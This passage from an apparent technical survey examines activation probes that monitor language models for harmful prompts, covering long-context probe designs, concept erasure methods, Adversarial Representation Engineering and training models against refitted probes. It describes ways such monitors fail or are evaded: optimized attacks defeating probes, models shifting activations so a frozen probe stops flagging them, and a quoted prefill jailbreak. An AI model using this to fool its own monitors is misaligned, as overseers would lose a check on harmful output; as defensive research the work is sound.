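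David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, used 13 benchmarks to test a way of improving a probe without new attack examples. They appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, then applied the probe at the end of that instruction. Average AUC on the held-out datasets rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that was already close to the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised AUC about as much as using "malicious" and "benign", although naming the concept helped at strict thresholds.

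Their results also show why developers should report each held-out type separately. On Llama, an instruction merely to read the message carefully lowered the average AUC by only 0.4 points, but the AUC on one dataset fell from 83 to 63 while gains on others offset most of the loss. An attacker could choose the type of attack on which the probe had become worse.

Once a developer adds a held-out attack type to the training set, they can no longer use it to test how the probe handles unfamiliar attacks, so each round of the loop leaves fewer types for testing. Good results on held-out types also don't show how the probe would handle an opponent who targets the probe itself. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found that optimized attacks can defeat probes, although some designs resist better than others (*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, 2026). Keenan, Leckie and Erfani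 found that refitting probes on confirmed evasive activations raised detection from 4.0% to 98.6% at a 1% false positive rate (*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, 2026). A developer needs to have such activations before refitting the probe.

### Long inputs and the design of the probe

Adding more data isn't always the most efficient remedy. Of the changes in input that Kramár and colleagues tested, moving from short to very long prompts hurt the performance of existing probe designs the most. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The harmful ones combined a short request with a similar amount of code.

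The failure comes from how a probe combines many tokens into one score. The simplest design scores each token and takes the mean. If the ten tokens of a harmful passage score 5 and the other 99,990 tokens score −1, the mean is −0.9994, so the passage has almost no effect. An attention probe instead takes a weighted average, with weights proportional to exp(q·y), where y is the token's activation after a small network has transformed it and q is a learned vector. A single relevant token among n others gets half the total weight only if its q·y exceeds theirs by ln n. That gap is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.7 for 900,000, so a probe trained on short prompts may not have learned a large enough gap for long ones.

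Kramár and colleagues therefore tried designs that use the highest score. MultiMax has several heads, each with its own learned vector v. Each head takes the largest value of v·y over all tokens, and the probe adds the results. The design they selected, the max of rolling means, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. They also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best ones.

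The table gives error rates in percent. The first two columns show false alarms on harmless prompts, and the others show missed attacks. The jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training using publicly known methods. The researchers excluded jailbreaks and adaptive red-teaming attacks from the training data, and set the probes' thresholds using only short prompts.

| Classifier | Short, harmless | Long, harmless | Short attacks | Long attacks | Jailbreaks | Adaptive red-teaming |
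|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Max of rolling means | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
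| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The two attention rows are the closest to a direct test of the loop, because they show what happens when developers add a type of input that the probe had failed on. The share of long attacks missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. The max of rolling means achieved a similar result with only short training prompts. The share of red-teaming attacks missed also fell, from 43.4% to 35.5%, even though neither attention probe had trained on any. Some of that gain may come from a looser threshold, because false alarms on ordinary short prompts doubled.

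Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of at least one. Real tokens aren't independent, but this effect probably explains the high false alarm rates of some of these designs. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The linear probe that takes the highest moving average looks best against adaptive red-teaming, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

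The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that escalate over several turns of conversation, though the training set contained only 41 such attacks. Training 100 copies of a probe from different random starting points and picking the best lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Changing the design helped more, with a gap of 3.9 points between typical copies of the linear mean probe and the best design.

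Combining a probe with a language model gave the lowest error. The probe classifies prompts that it scores very low or very high, and the language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. Kramár and colleagues report that combining a probe with Flash can give a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. None of these techniques greatly reduced the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe still missed more than two in five of the 431 red-teaming prompts, and Flash missed about one in five.

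### Surface words or meaning

A developer can test whether a probe has learned the concept by changing a prompt's meaning while keeping its surface features. *False Sense of Security* (2025) did this with cleaned versions of malicious prompts, which kept the original phrasing but were no longer harmful. In one comparison, a probe correctly classified all of the original AdvBench prompts but only 27.5% of the cleaned ones. On three other datasets, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37%. The paper attributes these drops to probes relying on trigger words and the phrasing typical of instructions. Cleaned prompts like these are also useful near misses for the loop.

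Another test compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos used XSTest because it pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each test held out one type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, so they must have used more than vocabulary. On a larger set of prompts from other sources, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged many harmless prompts that contained alarming language. A probe can therefore detect some meaning and still depend heavily on surface cues, and a single benchmark may show only one of these.

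*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probe scores to simpler features inside the model. Two first-layer features carried most of the signal for a toxicity probe, which suggests that the probe depended largely on individual words. For a sentiment probe, the most informative feature was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it seems to detect the type of text rather than its sentiment. A truthfulness probe relied on features from the middle layers and had no comparable early signal. Probes for some concepts may therefore need near misses with matching vocabulary more than others.

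The reverse test changes the words while keeping the meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, where each feature ideally represents one recognisable concept. Li and colleagues tried to disrupt these features by changing a single token in each prompt. On harmful prompts given to Gemma-2-9B, only 20% to 30% of the most active features stayed the same, and the change could switch off about 90% of the active features they targeted. Even replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features.

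Linear probes on the same models' activations still detected the broader concept, such as harmfulness or positive sentiment. The share of examples they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and by no more than 2.3 points in 11 of them. This supports using linear probes on the activations instead of individual autoencoder features when a monitor must tolerate changes in wording. Li and colleagues aimed the changes at the autoencoder features, so the result doesn't show that the probes would resist an attack aimed at them.

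Li and colleagues also treated the probe results as evidence that the altered prompts had kept their meaning. That is reasonable when the prompts aren't designed to fool the probe, but it would be circular in the training loop, because every prompt the probe missed would appear to have lost the concept.

### Choosing the layer

Moving a probe to a later layer doesn't guarantee that it depends less on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well a linear probe could recover the current token from each layer. Recovery became harder towards the middle of the model, then partly improved before declining again near the end. Wording most often distorted the results of the paper's tests of meaning in the middle layers, where the token was hardest to recover.

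In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), results varied by about 3 percentage points between layers of the same model and by about 8 between models. Later layers did better in one instruction-tuned model, but the trend was too weak to be conclusive in a second instruction-tuned model, and there was no trend in a base model. David and Fomin's classification instruction raised AUC on datasets left out of training by almost the same amount at two late layers of Gemma (3.1 and 3.2 points).

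*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) used probes that examine the first few tokens of the model's answer. Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and added a note that the empirical results are unsupported, so they should not guide the choice of layer. The paper had reported that probes at very early layers often failed on attack templates left out of training, and that a narrow set of harmless examples caused many false alarms.

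It is safer to choose the layer by testing on types of prompt left out when fitting the probe. Tsatsos did this using only the training groups, so that the final test prompts had no influence on the choice. The best layer varied with the group left out, from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. A developer who tests on only one held-out type could therefore easily pick a layer that suits that type and few others.

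## Alternating training of a probe and the model it edits

Better training prompts do little to protect a probe against fine-tuning, which can move the activations of all prompts at once. To address this, Zhang and colleagues introduced Adversarial Representation Engineering (ARE) at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. ARE refits the probe on the current model's activations, fine-tunes the model against the refitted probe, and repeats. Earlier researchers had trained networks and classifiers against each other to hide attributes such as gender. ARE applied the idea to changing what a chat model writes.

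### The two steps

ARE defines a concept with a target set of prompts that reliably bring out the desired behaviour and an anti-target set of prompts that do not. To make a model angrier, for example, a developer could use neutral prompts as the anti-target set and add "respond in an angry manner" to each one for the target set. Zhang and colleagues consider about 100 prompts per set sufficient, and a chatbot can write them.

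The probe has one hidden layer of 512 units. It takes the activation h at the last token of the prompt and returns the probability p(h) that h belongs to the target class. The paper's main text places the probe between 18 and 23 layers from the end of the model, but its appendix gives the last five layers. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to try both.

With N prompts in total, one round works as follows:

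1. Run every prompt through the current model and record the activations.
2. Update the probe's weights to lower its classification loss, −(1/N) [ Σ over target prompts of log p(h) + Σ over anti-target prompts of log(1 − p(h)) ].
3. Hold the probe fixed and update the model's low-rank adapters to lower −(1/N) Σ over all prompts of log p(h).
4. Start the next round with the edited model and the current probe.

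The loss in step 3 treats every prompt as if it should belong to the target class. Its gradient with respect to a prompt's score has magnitude 1 − p(h), which is 0.9 for an anti-target prompt with p(h) = 0.1 and 0.1 for a target prompt with p(h) = 0.9. Training therefore mostly moves the anti-target prompts, but it also keeps pushing the target prompts further in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 rounds of the procedure on Llama-2-7B-Chat in about 30 minutes. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weaker safety training, they ran only three rounds, in about three minutes.

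### How far the likeness to generative adversarial networks goes

Zhang and colleagues modelled ARE on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 method for producing realistic images. A GAN trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images to fool it. In ARE, the language model corresponds to the generator and the probe to the discriminator.

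Unlike the photographs in a GAN, which never change, ARE's target activations come from the model under training, so an update that moves the anti-target activations moves the target activations too. The intended result is for the anti-target activations to move to where the target activations started. But training could also make the two sets alike by moving both somewhere new, or by discarding information that distinguishes them and that the model needs for other tasks.

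A GAN's discriminator also classifies the finished image, while the probe receives an intermediate activation that later layers turn into text. Even if the activations at the last token match exactly, later layers can attend to earlier tokens whose activations still differ. The edited model might therefore write different text for the two sets even when the probe can't distinguish their activations.

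Zhang and colleagues claim that ARE edits a model without compromising its baseline performance. Neither loss contains a term for performance on ordinary tasks, so this claim depends on separate tests, such as their measurements of repetition and diversity in the edited model's text.

### When the probe can no longer separate the sets

Training can stop once the probe can't separate the two sets. If they are equally large, its loss is then lowest when it assigns every activation a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. A linear probe reaches this point by setting its weights to zero. The model then receives no gradient from the probe, so training stalls by itself.

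The stopping value depends on the balance of the sets. If 90% of the prompts belong to one set, a probe that has learned only this proportion has a loss of 0.325. Small gaps below the stopping value also matter. If a feature is present in 60% of the target activations and 40% of the anti-target ones, a probe that uses it classifies 60% of activations correctly, but its loss is 0.673.

A developer should measure this loss on prompts that were not used to refit the probe. Zhang and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 examples, while a Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 entries. With fewer examples than entries, a linear probe can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A loss near 0.693 on the training prompts may therefore only show that the probe had too few updates to adapt to the changes in the model.

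### Effects on refusals and truthful answers

Zhang and colleagues tested a protective edit on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, using GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that search for wording that makes a model comply. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused. The prompt-based defences add either a safety reminder or examples of refusals to the input, and the table gives the better result of the two in each case.

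| Model and attack | No defence | Prompt-based defence | ARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 51.3 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoDAN | 70.0 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 3.5 | 18.4 | 32.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 3.2 | 12.3 | 44.3 |

The Vicuna results are inconsistent. The remaining attack success rates are given as 41.1% for AutoDAN and 28.8% for GCG in the paper's text, but its table implies 55.7% and 67.7%. If the table is correct, the edited Vicuna still complied with more than half of the requests under either attack. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they reran the attack searches on the edited models. Attack prompts optimized for the original weights might fail on any fine-tuned version, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

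For the truthfulness edit, they took 500 general instructions and added "Please give a truthful answer" to half of them. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 30.35% to 52.14% for Llama2-7B and from 40.51% to 52.14% for Mistral-7B. The identical final figures could be a coincidence or a copying error. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 817 (52.14% is 426), so the gains probably don't come from excluding unanswered questions.

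Giving the unedited models the same instruction raised their accuracy only to 34.27% and 46.02%. The edited models did better than these instructed models, whose behaviour defined the target set. They could do so because the loss keeps pushing all prompts towards the target class, past the point where the target set began. Their higher accuracy also means that the edit did more than make the model act as though the instruction were always present, but the results don't show what else changed. The same procedure can also run in the unsafe direction.

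Zhang and colleagues compare ARE with prompts, other ways of fine-tuning, and methods that shift activations while the model runs, but not with fine-tuning against a frozen probe. The results show that ARE can change behaviour substantially, but without that comparison they don't show how much of the change depends on refitting the probe. The paper also doesn't report fitting a new probe to the edited model to see whether the concept is still linearly decodable.

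The evidence that activations from malicious and normal prompts nearly overlap after editing is a two-dimensional plot of 256 prompts after 30 rounds. Such a plot can hide differences in the other dimensions, and related work on removing concepts suggests this could happen.

### R-LACE: a game between a probe and a projection

A developer may want to prevent probes from detecting a concept in a model's activations, rather than change a behaviour. The usual example is gender, which an employer may want to keep out of a system that sorts biographies by profession. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) treat this as a game between two players. One fits a linear probe for the concept, and the other edits the activations before the probe receives them. The language model's weights stay fixed.

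The edit is a projection P, which removes up to k directions from every activation. For one direction u of length 1, it gives Ph = h − (u·h)u. If u is the first axis, for instance, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Their method, R-LACE, looks for a solution to

min over w max over P of Σ L( w·(Ph), y ).

This is the objective of adversarial training with a projection in place of the small change δ. The opponent can move an activation any distance but must apply the same projection to every activation. Unlike in adversarial training, the developer keeps the opponent's projection and discards the probe. As *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) points out, the probe never receives the original activations, so it has no clean examples to help it recover the concept.

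Projections are awkward to optimize because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Averaging one that removes the first axis with one that removes the second gives a matrix that halves both coordinates and removes neither. R-LACE therefore searches over all such averages, which are symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed sum of eigenvalues. It repeats three operations:

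1. Take a gradient step on w to reduce the probe's loss.
2. Take a gradient step on P to increase that loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the permitted set.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a probe, removes the probe's direction w, and repeats. It often has to remove many directions. The earlier example of two features with means of 1 and 0.2 and variances of 1 and 0.01 shows why. After the best linear probe's direction, (1, 20), is removed, a new probe still reaches 84% accuracy, whereas removing the difference between the class means, (1, 0.2), reduces accuracy to 50% in one step. For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the best direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the label, which for two classes is the direction of the difference between their means.

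"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" tests R-LACE on BERT, a 2018 language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. The tests use BERT both with its original weights and after fine-tuning to predict profession. The table gives the percentage accuracy of gender and profession classifiers after each edit.

| Model and edit | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.3 | 79.1 |
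| Original BERT, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| Original BERT, INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| Original BERT, INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9 | 85.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6 | 85.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned against a linear probe | 99.2 | 84.9 |
| BERT fine-tuned against a probe with hidden units | 99.6 | 84.9 |
| Always guessing the most common label | 53.5 | 30.0 |

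R-LACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about the level of guessing, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting profession. However, the guarantee covers only linear probes. In a similar experiment on word vectors, the accuracy of linear probes fell to almost 50%, but two kinds of non-linear classifier still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy.

The two models that Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned against a probe are the closest parallel to ARE in these results. In both, training updated the model and the probe together, and the probe's accuracy fell almost to chance. Yet new probes fitted afterwards recovered gender more accurately from these models than from the model fine-tuned without a probe. Training had defeated one particular probe but left the information in the activations. The same could happen with ARE, whose stopping rule also relies on the probe used in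 training, so fitting a new probe after training is an essential check. These results don't show that ARE fails in the same way, because BERT is much smaller than the models Zhang and colleagues edited and the task was different.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that hides a concept

The condition for hiding a concept from linear probes is simple enough to solve without adversarial training. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equivalently, every entry of the activation must have zero covariance with the label. The result holds for losses that are convex in the score, such as the logistic loss.

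One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss over several scores is at least the loss at their average. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, the probe therefore can do no better than giving every example the same score. For the other direction, suppose the best probe under logistic loss has weights of zero. The gradient of the loss is then zero at that point, which requires the class means to be equal.

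Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − μ · (w·(h − m)) / (w·μ), with w = Σ⁻¹μ.

Here μ is the difference between the class means, m is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The edit measures how far an activation lies along w, the direction of the best linear probe, and moves it along μ by the matching amount. R-LACE's projection uses the same direction to measure the activation and to move it.

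In the example with two features, an ordinary projection that removes the direction (1, 0.2) hides the concept but leaves only 0.2% of the first feature's variance within each class. LEACE hides the concept equally well and keeps 80% of that variance. Its mean squared change is 1.25, compared with 2.00 for the projection.

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance about 100 times faster than R-LACE, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%. LEACE also needed to remove only 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing the most common one.

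Removing a concept can do much more damage when the model depends on it. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which edits every layer in order and fits each edit to activations that already reflect the earlier ones. Although LEACE makes the smallest possible change at each layer, removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. For Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 for predicting words by their frequency alone.

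The guarantee is also limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal class means can still leave a linear score informative under AUROC. Suppose negative examples always score 0, while positive examples score −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a probe trained with logistic loss learns nothing. Yet classifying scores below −0.5 as positive identifies 90% of the positive examples with no false positives. A loss of 0.693 from a fully fitted linear probe therefore doesn't prove that two sets of activations are the same.

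Developers can also add constraints that protect a particular task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's condition and preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label.

### Deep Concept Removal: accounting for the probe's response

R-LACE and LEACE edit the activations of a trained model. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) instead train the network so that the concept doesn't form. They placed linear probes at several layers of image classifiers. The labelled examples of the concept can come from a separate dataset, so the main training data needs no concept labels.

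At each chosen layer, the best probe v* minimizes the logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖v‖² on the concept examples. The network minimizes its ordinary task loss plus a multiple of ‖v*‖² for each of these layers. Klochkov and colleagues call this penalty a heuristic, but it is closely related to LEACE. If there are equally many positive and negative examples, v* is zero exactly when the two class means are equal, which is the condition LEACE enforces. This follows from setting the gradient at v = 0 to zero.

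The network's update has to account for how v* changes with the network's weights W, and no formula gives v* directly. However, the gradient of the probe's loss F with respect to v is always zero at v*. Differentiating that condition gives the implicit gradient:

dv*/dW = −(∂²F/∂v²)⁻¹ · ∂²F/∂v∂W.

This describes how a fully refitted probe would respond to a small change in the network. Layers can have up to 800,000 outputs, so the matrix they would need to invert would not fit in memory. Klochkov and colleagues instead use an algebraic identity to solve a much smaller system, whose size depends on the number of examples.

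ARE leaves out this response by treating the probe as fixed during each model update. That would be exact if the model were trained to maximize the loss of a fully fitted probe, because small changes to the probe's weights have no first-order effect on a loss that is already at its minimum. But ARE's model loss differs from its probe loss, so the probe's response can matter. Updating the probe every round only partly makes up for this, since each probe update comes after the model has changed.

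The network can lower a penalty on ‖v*‖² without making the concept harder to read, by scaling up its activations. If it doubles them all, a probe needs only half the weights to produce the same scores. Klochkov and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the activations to a standard size with batch normalization.

The choice of which layers to probe had a large effect. In one test, Klochkov and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with added stripes whose angle revealed the answer, then tested them on digits without stripes. With a probe only at the last layer before the output, two networks reached about 97% and 98% accuracy, close to the 99% from ordinary training on plain digits. A third network, whose middle layers were much wider than its last one, reached only 84%, but adding a probe at its widest layer raised accuracy to about 98%. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that the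 concept becomes mixed with useful features when a wide layer feeds into a narrow one, so probes should go before that point.

On photographs, they measured accuracy on whichever combination of class and concept the network handled worst. This accuracy rose from 79.7% with ordinary training to 83.9% for recognising blond hair regardless of gender, but fell from 85.5% to 68.2% for telling waterbirds from landbirds regardless of background. They attribute the drop to low-level features, such as backgrounds, being harder to remove. In a separate test on portraits of professors and schoolteachers, a gender probe at the last layer did no better than chance, while probes for glasses and youth lost only a little accuracy. They did not test language models, and they report that the method does not scale well to larger networks.

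### Two different end states

R-LACE, LEACE and Deep Concept Removal aim to make a concept unreadable to a probe. An edit can instead change the model's behaviour while leaving the concept readable. An operator needs this kind of edit if they want a model to refuse harmful requests and a probe to still detect those requests.

Making a concept unreadable may not change the model's behaviour. On fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the typical gap between how often a profession classifier recognised women and men in the same profession fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. On the original BERT, LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier raised it to 0.158.

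A likely reason is that these methods equalize the average activations of women and men across all professions combined. The averages for women and men can still differ within a single profession, such as nursing or surgery, as long as the differences cancel overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes a constraint on the whole dataset from one within each category of the task.

Some behaviour depends on the concept staying readable. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has to represent the difference somewhere. If an edit merged the two kinds of request throughout the model, the model would have to treat them alike. ARE's results on refusals don't rule out that it does, because the table reports only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. The truthfulness edit doesn't have this problem, because its two sets differ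 systematically only in an added instruction, so a model can treat them alike and still distinguish one question from another.

Whether a loss of 0.693 is a sensible goal therefore depends on how the developer chooses the two sets. Merging the sets can produce the intended behaviour if they differ only in how the model should respond. But if they differ in what the user is asking for, training should stop while the probe can still separate them, or include another objective that keeps them apart.

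## Refitting the probe while the model is trained against it

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which researchers in Zurich and Tübingen released in September 2026, includes the two checks missing from the experiments on Adversarial Representation Engineering: a frozen probe for comparison and a new probe fitted to the finished model. Its main finding is that training changes the model's behaviour far more when the probe is refitted after every update than when it stays frozen.

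### One round of training

For harmfulness, the researchers started with two chat models that comply with most harmful requests. One is an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Abliteration estimates which direction in activation space accompanies refusals and removes it from the model's weights. The other is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

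They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled answers. Every token inherits the label of its answer, so even an ordinary word in a harmful answer counts as harmful. The honesty probes use examples from Liars' Bench in which an instruction tells a model to lie. Training then repeats these steps, 50 times for harmfulness and 30 times for honesty:

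1. Sample eight prompts of each kind and let the current model answer them. Answers that the model under training writes itself are called on-policy completions.
2. Score the activation of every answer token with the probe.
3. Hold the probe fixed and update the model's low-rank adapters to reduce the loss.
4. Run the labelled answers through the changed model and refit the probe on the new activations.

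For T answer tokens and K probes, the loss in step 3 is

(1/T) Σ over tokens Σ over probes of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL.

The first part is a hinge loss. A token with a score of +2 adds 3 to the sum, and one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5. A token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing and contributes no gradient. A logistic loss, whose gradient never reaches zero, gave almost the same trade-off between safety and ordinary performance.

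The KL term penalizes the edited model for departing from the original model on harmless exchanges from a separate dataset. It compares the original model's probabilities for the next token, p₀, with the edited model's, p, by adding up p₀ · log(p₀/p) over the possible tokens. The penalty is this divergence times β, which was 16 for Mistral and Qwen and 4 for Llama. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the edited model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.14. With β = 16, the penalty is 2.3, the same as the hinge loss for a token with a score of +1.3.

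The researchers compared single probes with sets of 16 at the same layer. A set flags a token if any of its probes gives a positive score. During fitting, harmless tokens must score below −1 on all 16 probes, while each harmful token only has to score above +1 on its assigned probe. Different probes can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm. Single probes and sets each come in a linear version and a version with hidden units. The harmfulness probes read layer 19, and the honesty probes read layers 20 to 35.

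Step 4 depends on the regime. A frozen probe skips it. A continuously updated probe starts from its current weights and takes another 2,000 fitting steps, or 500 for a set of 16. A retrained probe starts from scratch each time.

### Why a frozen probe fails

Suppose a frozen probe gives harmful answers an average score of +2 and harmless ones −2. If we ignore the spread around these averages, the loss is 3 on a harmful token and 0 on a harmless one. The adapters can bring the loss to zero by adding the same vector to every activation, chosen to lower every score by 4. Harmful answers then score −2 and harmless ones −6, but the two classes are still 4 apart, and a new boundary at −4 separates them as well as the old one did at 0. The KL anchor does not prevent this shift if later layers cancel it, because the anchor compares only output probabilities.

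In the frozen runs, the average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together in this way. The probe loss reached zero, but harmfulness on 100 JailbreakBench requests stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how much usable harmful content an answer contains. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) reports the same shift, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

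Refitting cancels the shift. In the example, raising b by 4 is enough to make harmful answers score +2 again. The directions of the refitted probes also rotated by up to about 90 degrees from where they started.

This explains why the evasion stops working, but not why the model's answers improve. A likely reason is that the probe is refitted on a fixed set of labelled answers, while the loss applies to answers the model has just written. The next refit cancels any shift in activations that affects both sets in the same way. But if the model starts to answer a request for bomb instructions with a cooking recipe, its own answers score as harmless while the labelled harmful answers still score as harmful, and refitting the probe doesn't undo that change.

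### Harmfulness under direct requests and attacks

From each run, the researchers chose one version of the model for further tests: the one with the lowest JailbreakBench score among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's ordinary performance. They gave these models 40 requests from another collection, ClearHarm, in three ways: directly, with a suffix optimized by GCG, and with a prefill attack, which starts the model's answer with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:". The table gives StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer. "Set" means 16 probes with hidden units. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and the researchers used 750 pairs of answers for it.

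| | Mistral, direct | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, prefill | Llama, direct | Llama, GCG | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Frozen set | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
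| Updated set | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Retrained set | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The gap between frozen and refitted probes is large in almost every column. It is less clear whether a set of probes works better than a single probe. The updated set did better than the updated single probe, but the retrained set did worse than the retrained single probe on Llama. In a separate evaluation on the same 40 requests, the two updated Llama models scored 0.35 and 0.13 on direct requests, instead of 0.22 and 0.05, so differences of about 0.1 are weak evidence. Varying the number of probes in a set from 1 to 64 made little difference on Mistral.

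The GCG columns are harder to interpret. Before training, both models scored lower under the attack than on direct requests, so the suffix must have made an already compliant model's answers less useful. A low GCG score can therefore reflect less useful answers as well as resistance. The prefill attack has less of this problem. Under it, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its normal safety training, scored 0.59, compared with 0.07 for the updated set.

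None of the attacks targeted the probes or the models' training method. The researchers acknowledge this, cite Bailey and colleagues' work on optimized attacks, and conclude that the results cannot show that the models are secure.

Abliteration, one of two further tests that changed the models' weights, raised the original Llama's score on direct requests from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They usually redirected the request, gave an answer with no usable content or produced disrupted text, so there was little refusal behaviour for abliteration to remove. Three of the four models trained with retrained probes were less resistant, and their scores rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

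Ordinary fine-tuning did far more damage. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the Llama model from the updated set rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrides a small update made to a model that had already lost its refusals. A developer using this method would have to apply it last, or repeat it after any later fine-tuning.

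### Honesty under pressure

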